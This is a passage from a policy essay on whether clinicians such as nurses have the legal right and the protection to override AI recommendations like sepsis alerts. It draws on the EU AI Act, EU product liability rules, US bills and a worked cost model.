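Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital would be in breach if it made a nurse responsible for overseeing a model but didn't let her depart from its recommendations. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

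The Act makes it harder to follow a system's output than to override it when the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Member states can drop this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

Neither article mentions punishing workers for overrides. A worker could reasonably argue that someone who gets a warning for every override has no real authority, and that the employer has therefore broken Article 26. But that argument leads to a fine for the employer, of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and doesn't cancel the warning. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report a breach of the Act, which is different from overriding a recommendation. An overseer who lost their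 job would mostly have to rely on national employment law.

The AI Act also leaves compensation to other laws. One of them, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Under it, the maker of a defective product owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. A nurse's failure to catch the software's error would be such an omission. This protects the injured patient more than AB 2575 would have, because that bill would still have let the developer argue about how to divide responsibility.

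In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the oversight duties in the EU AI Act. For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and emergency triage, the agreement moves the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moves the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Many sepsis alerts would probably count as medical devices and get the later date.

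### Does a right help if liability remains?

Sceptics can object that a legal right to override will change little if the operator still expects to lose a lawsuit. McLaughlin and Spiess's model gives a way to test this. In the earlier sepsis example, a needless treatment costs 1, a missed case costs 9, and a blame penalty of 10 lowers the nurse's threshold for treating from 10 to 5 percent. Suppose 6 points of the penalty come from her employer and 4 from lawsuits and the licensing board. A ban on retaliation that worked perfectly would leave the 4, and her threshold would be

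$$\frac{1}{1 + 9 + 4} \approx 7.1\%$$

She would now leave a patient with a 6 percent chance of sepsis untreated, which is the right decision in this example. But she would still treat the patient with an 8 percent chance. The ban would have to remove at least 7.5 of the 10 points to change that decision.

The objection is therefore partly right. Protecting the nurse only from her employer would change her decisions when she is fairly sure the machine is wrong, but not when she has more doubt. The effect of this protection would depend on how much of the fear of blame concerns the employer, which nobody has measured. Beebe spoke of discipline, while physicians in interviews spoke more of lawsuits. Mock jurors did side against a radiologist more often when the AI had correctly flagged the scan.

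A law also can't prevent every unpleasant consequence of overriding a recommendation. The federal bill would bar a hospital from giving a nurse worse shifts for rejecting an alert, but her colleagues could still sigh when she rejected one. Such small signs of disapproval can discourage overrides more than a severe but rare punishment.

The more modest provisions of these bills may help more than the sceptics expect. If UC Davis described its rules correctly, Beebe already had the right to use her judgement but didn't know it or didn't believe it. The U.S. Senate bill would require employers to tell staff that they may override automated recommendations, and to train them in how and when to do it. These measures cost little and would work even if no nurse ever filed a complaint.

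Lawmakers could go further and protect clinicians from lawsuits over overrides, but then an injured patient might get nothing unless the hospital or the developer paid instead. Such immunity would also remove more than the blame penalty, which would disappear if a nurse faced the same liability for a missed case with or without an alert. Courts could move towards equal liability by letting jurors hear how often the alerts are false. Hiding the alert from jurors would go too far, since a warning is some evidence that the patient was ill.

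### Does a right protect bad overrides?

The hospitals' fear is the opposite one, that protected nurses will override too much. The same example shows that the concern is serious. In the hypothetical hospital, removing the blame penalty lowers the total cost from 370 to 347, because nurses can safely reject the 103 alerts that come with a reassuring sign. That leaves 167 alerts, of which 72 are true. If a nurse dismisses one of these without looking at the patient, the average cost is

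$$\frac{72 \times 9 - 95 \times 1}{167} \approx 3.3$$

so seven careless overrides would wipe out the whole gain of 23.

The numbers are invented, and overriding a worse alert would bring a larger gain, but the example shows why a law shouldn't protect every override. Both bills try to limit protection to overrides that involve professional judgement. A nurse who silences an alert from the corridor has arguably exercised no judgement, so her employer could still discipline her. If she examined the patient first, she would be protected even if her decision was wrong.

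Newsom's objection about expertise applies here, because someone has to decide which nurse is which. It would also apply to the federal bill, under which the Labor Department would investigate retaliation complaints. The department already handles complaints from airline workers who say their employers punished them for raising safety concerns. It asks whether the worker reasonably believed there was a violation and whether raising the concern contributed to the punishment, and it doesn't need to establish that the aircraft was unsafe.

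A revised California bill could divide the work in a similar way. The Labor Commissioner would decide whether the override was a reason for the punishment, and the state's nursing board, or a panel of practising nurses, would decide whether a competent nurse could have made the same decision given what was known at the time. The US nuclear regulator used a comparable test when it promised to act only against emergency departures that were unreasonable in the circumstances. The hospital could still discipline careless staff, and it would know in advance who would judge the clinical question.
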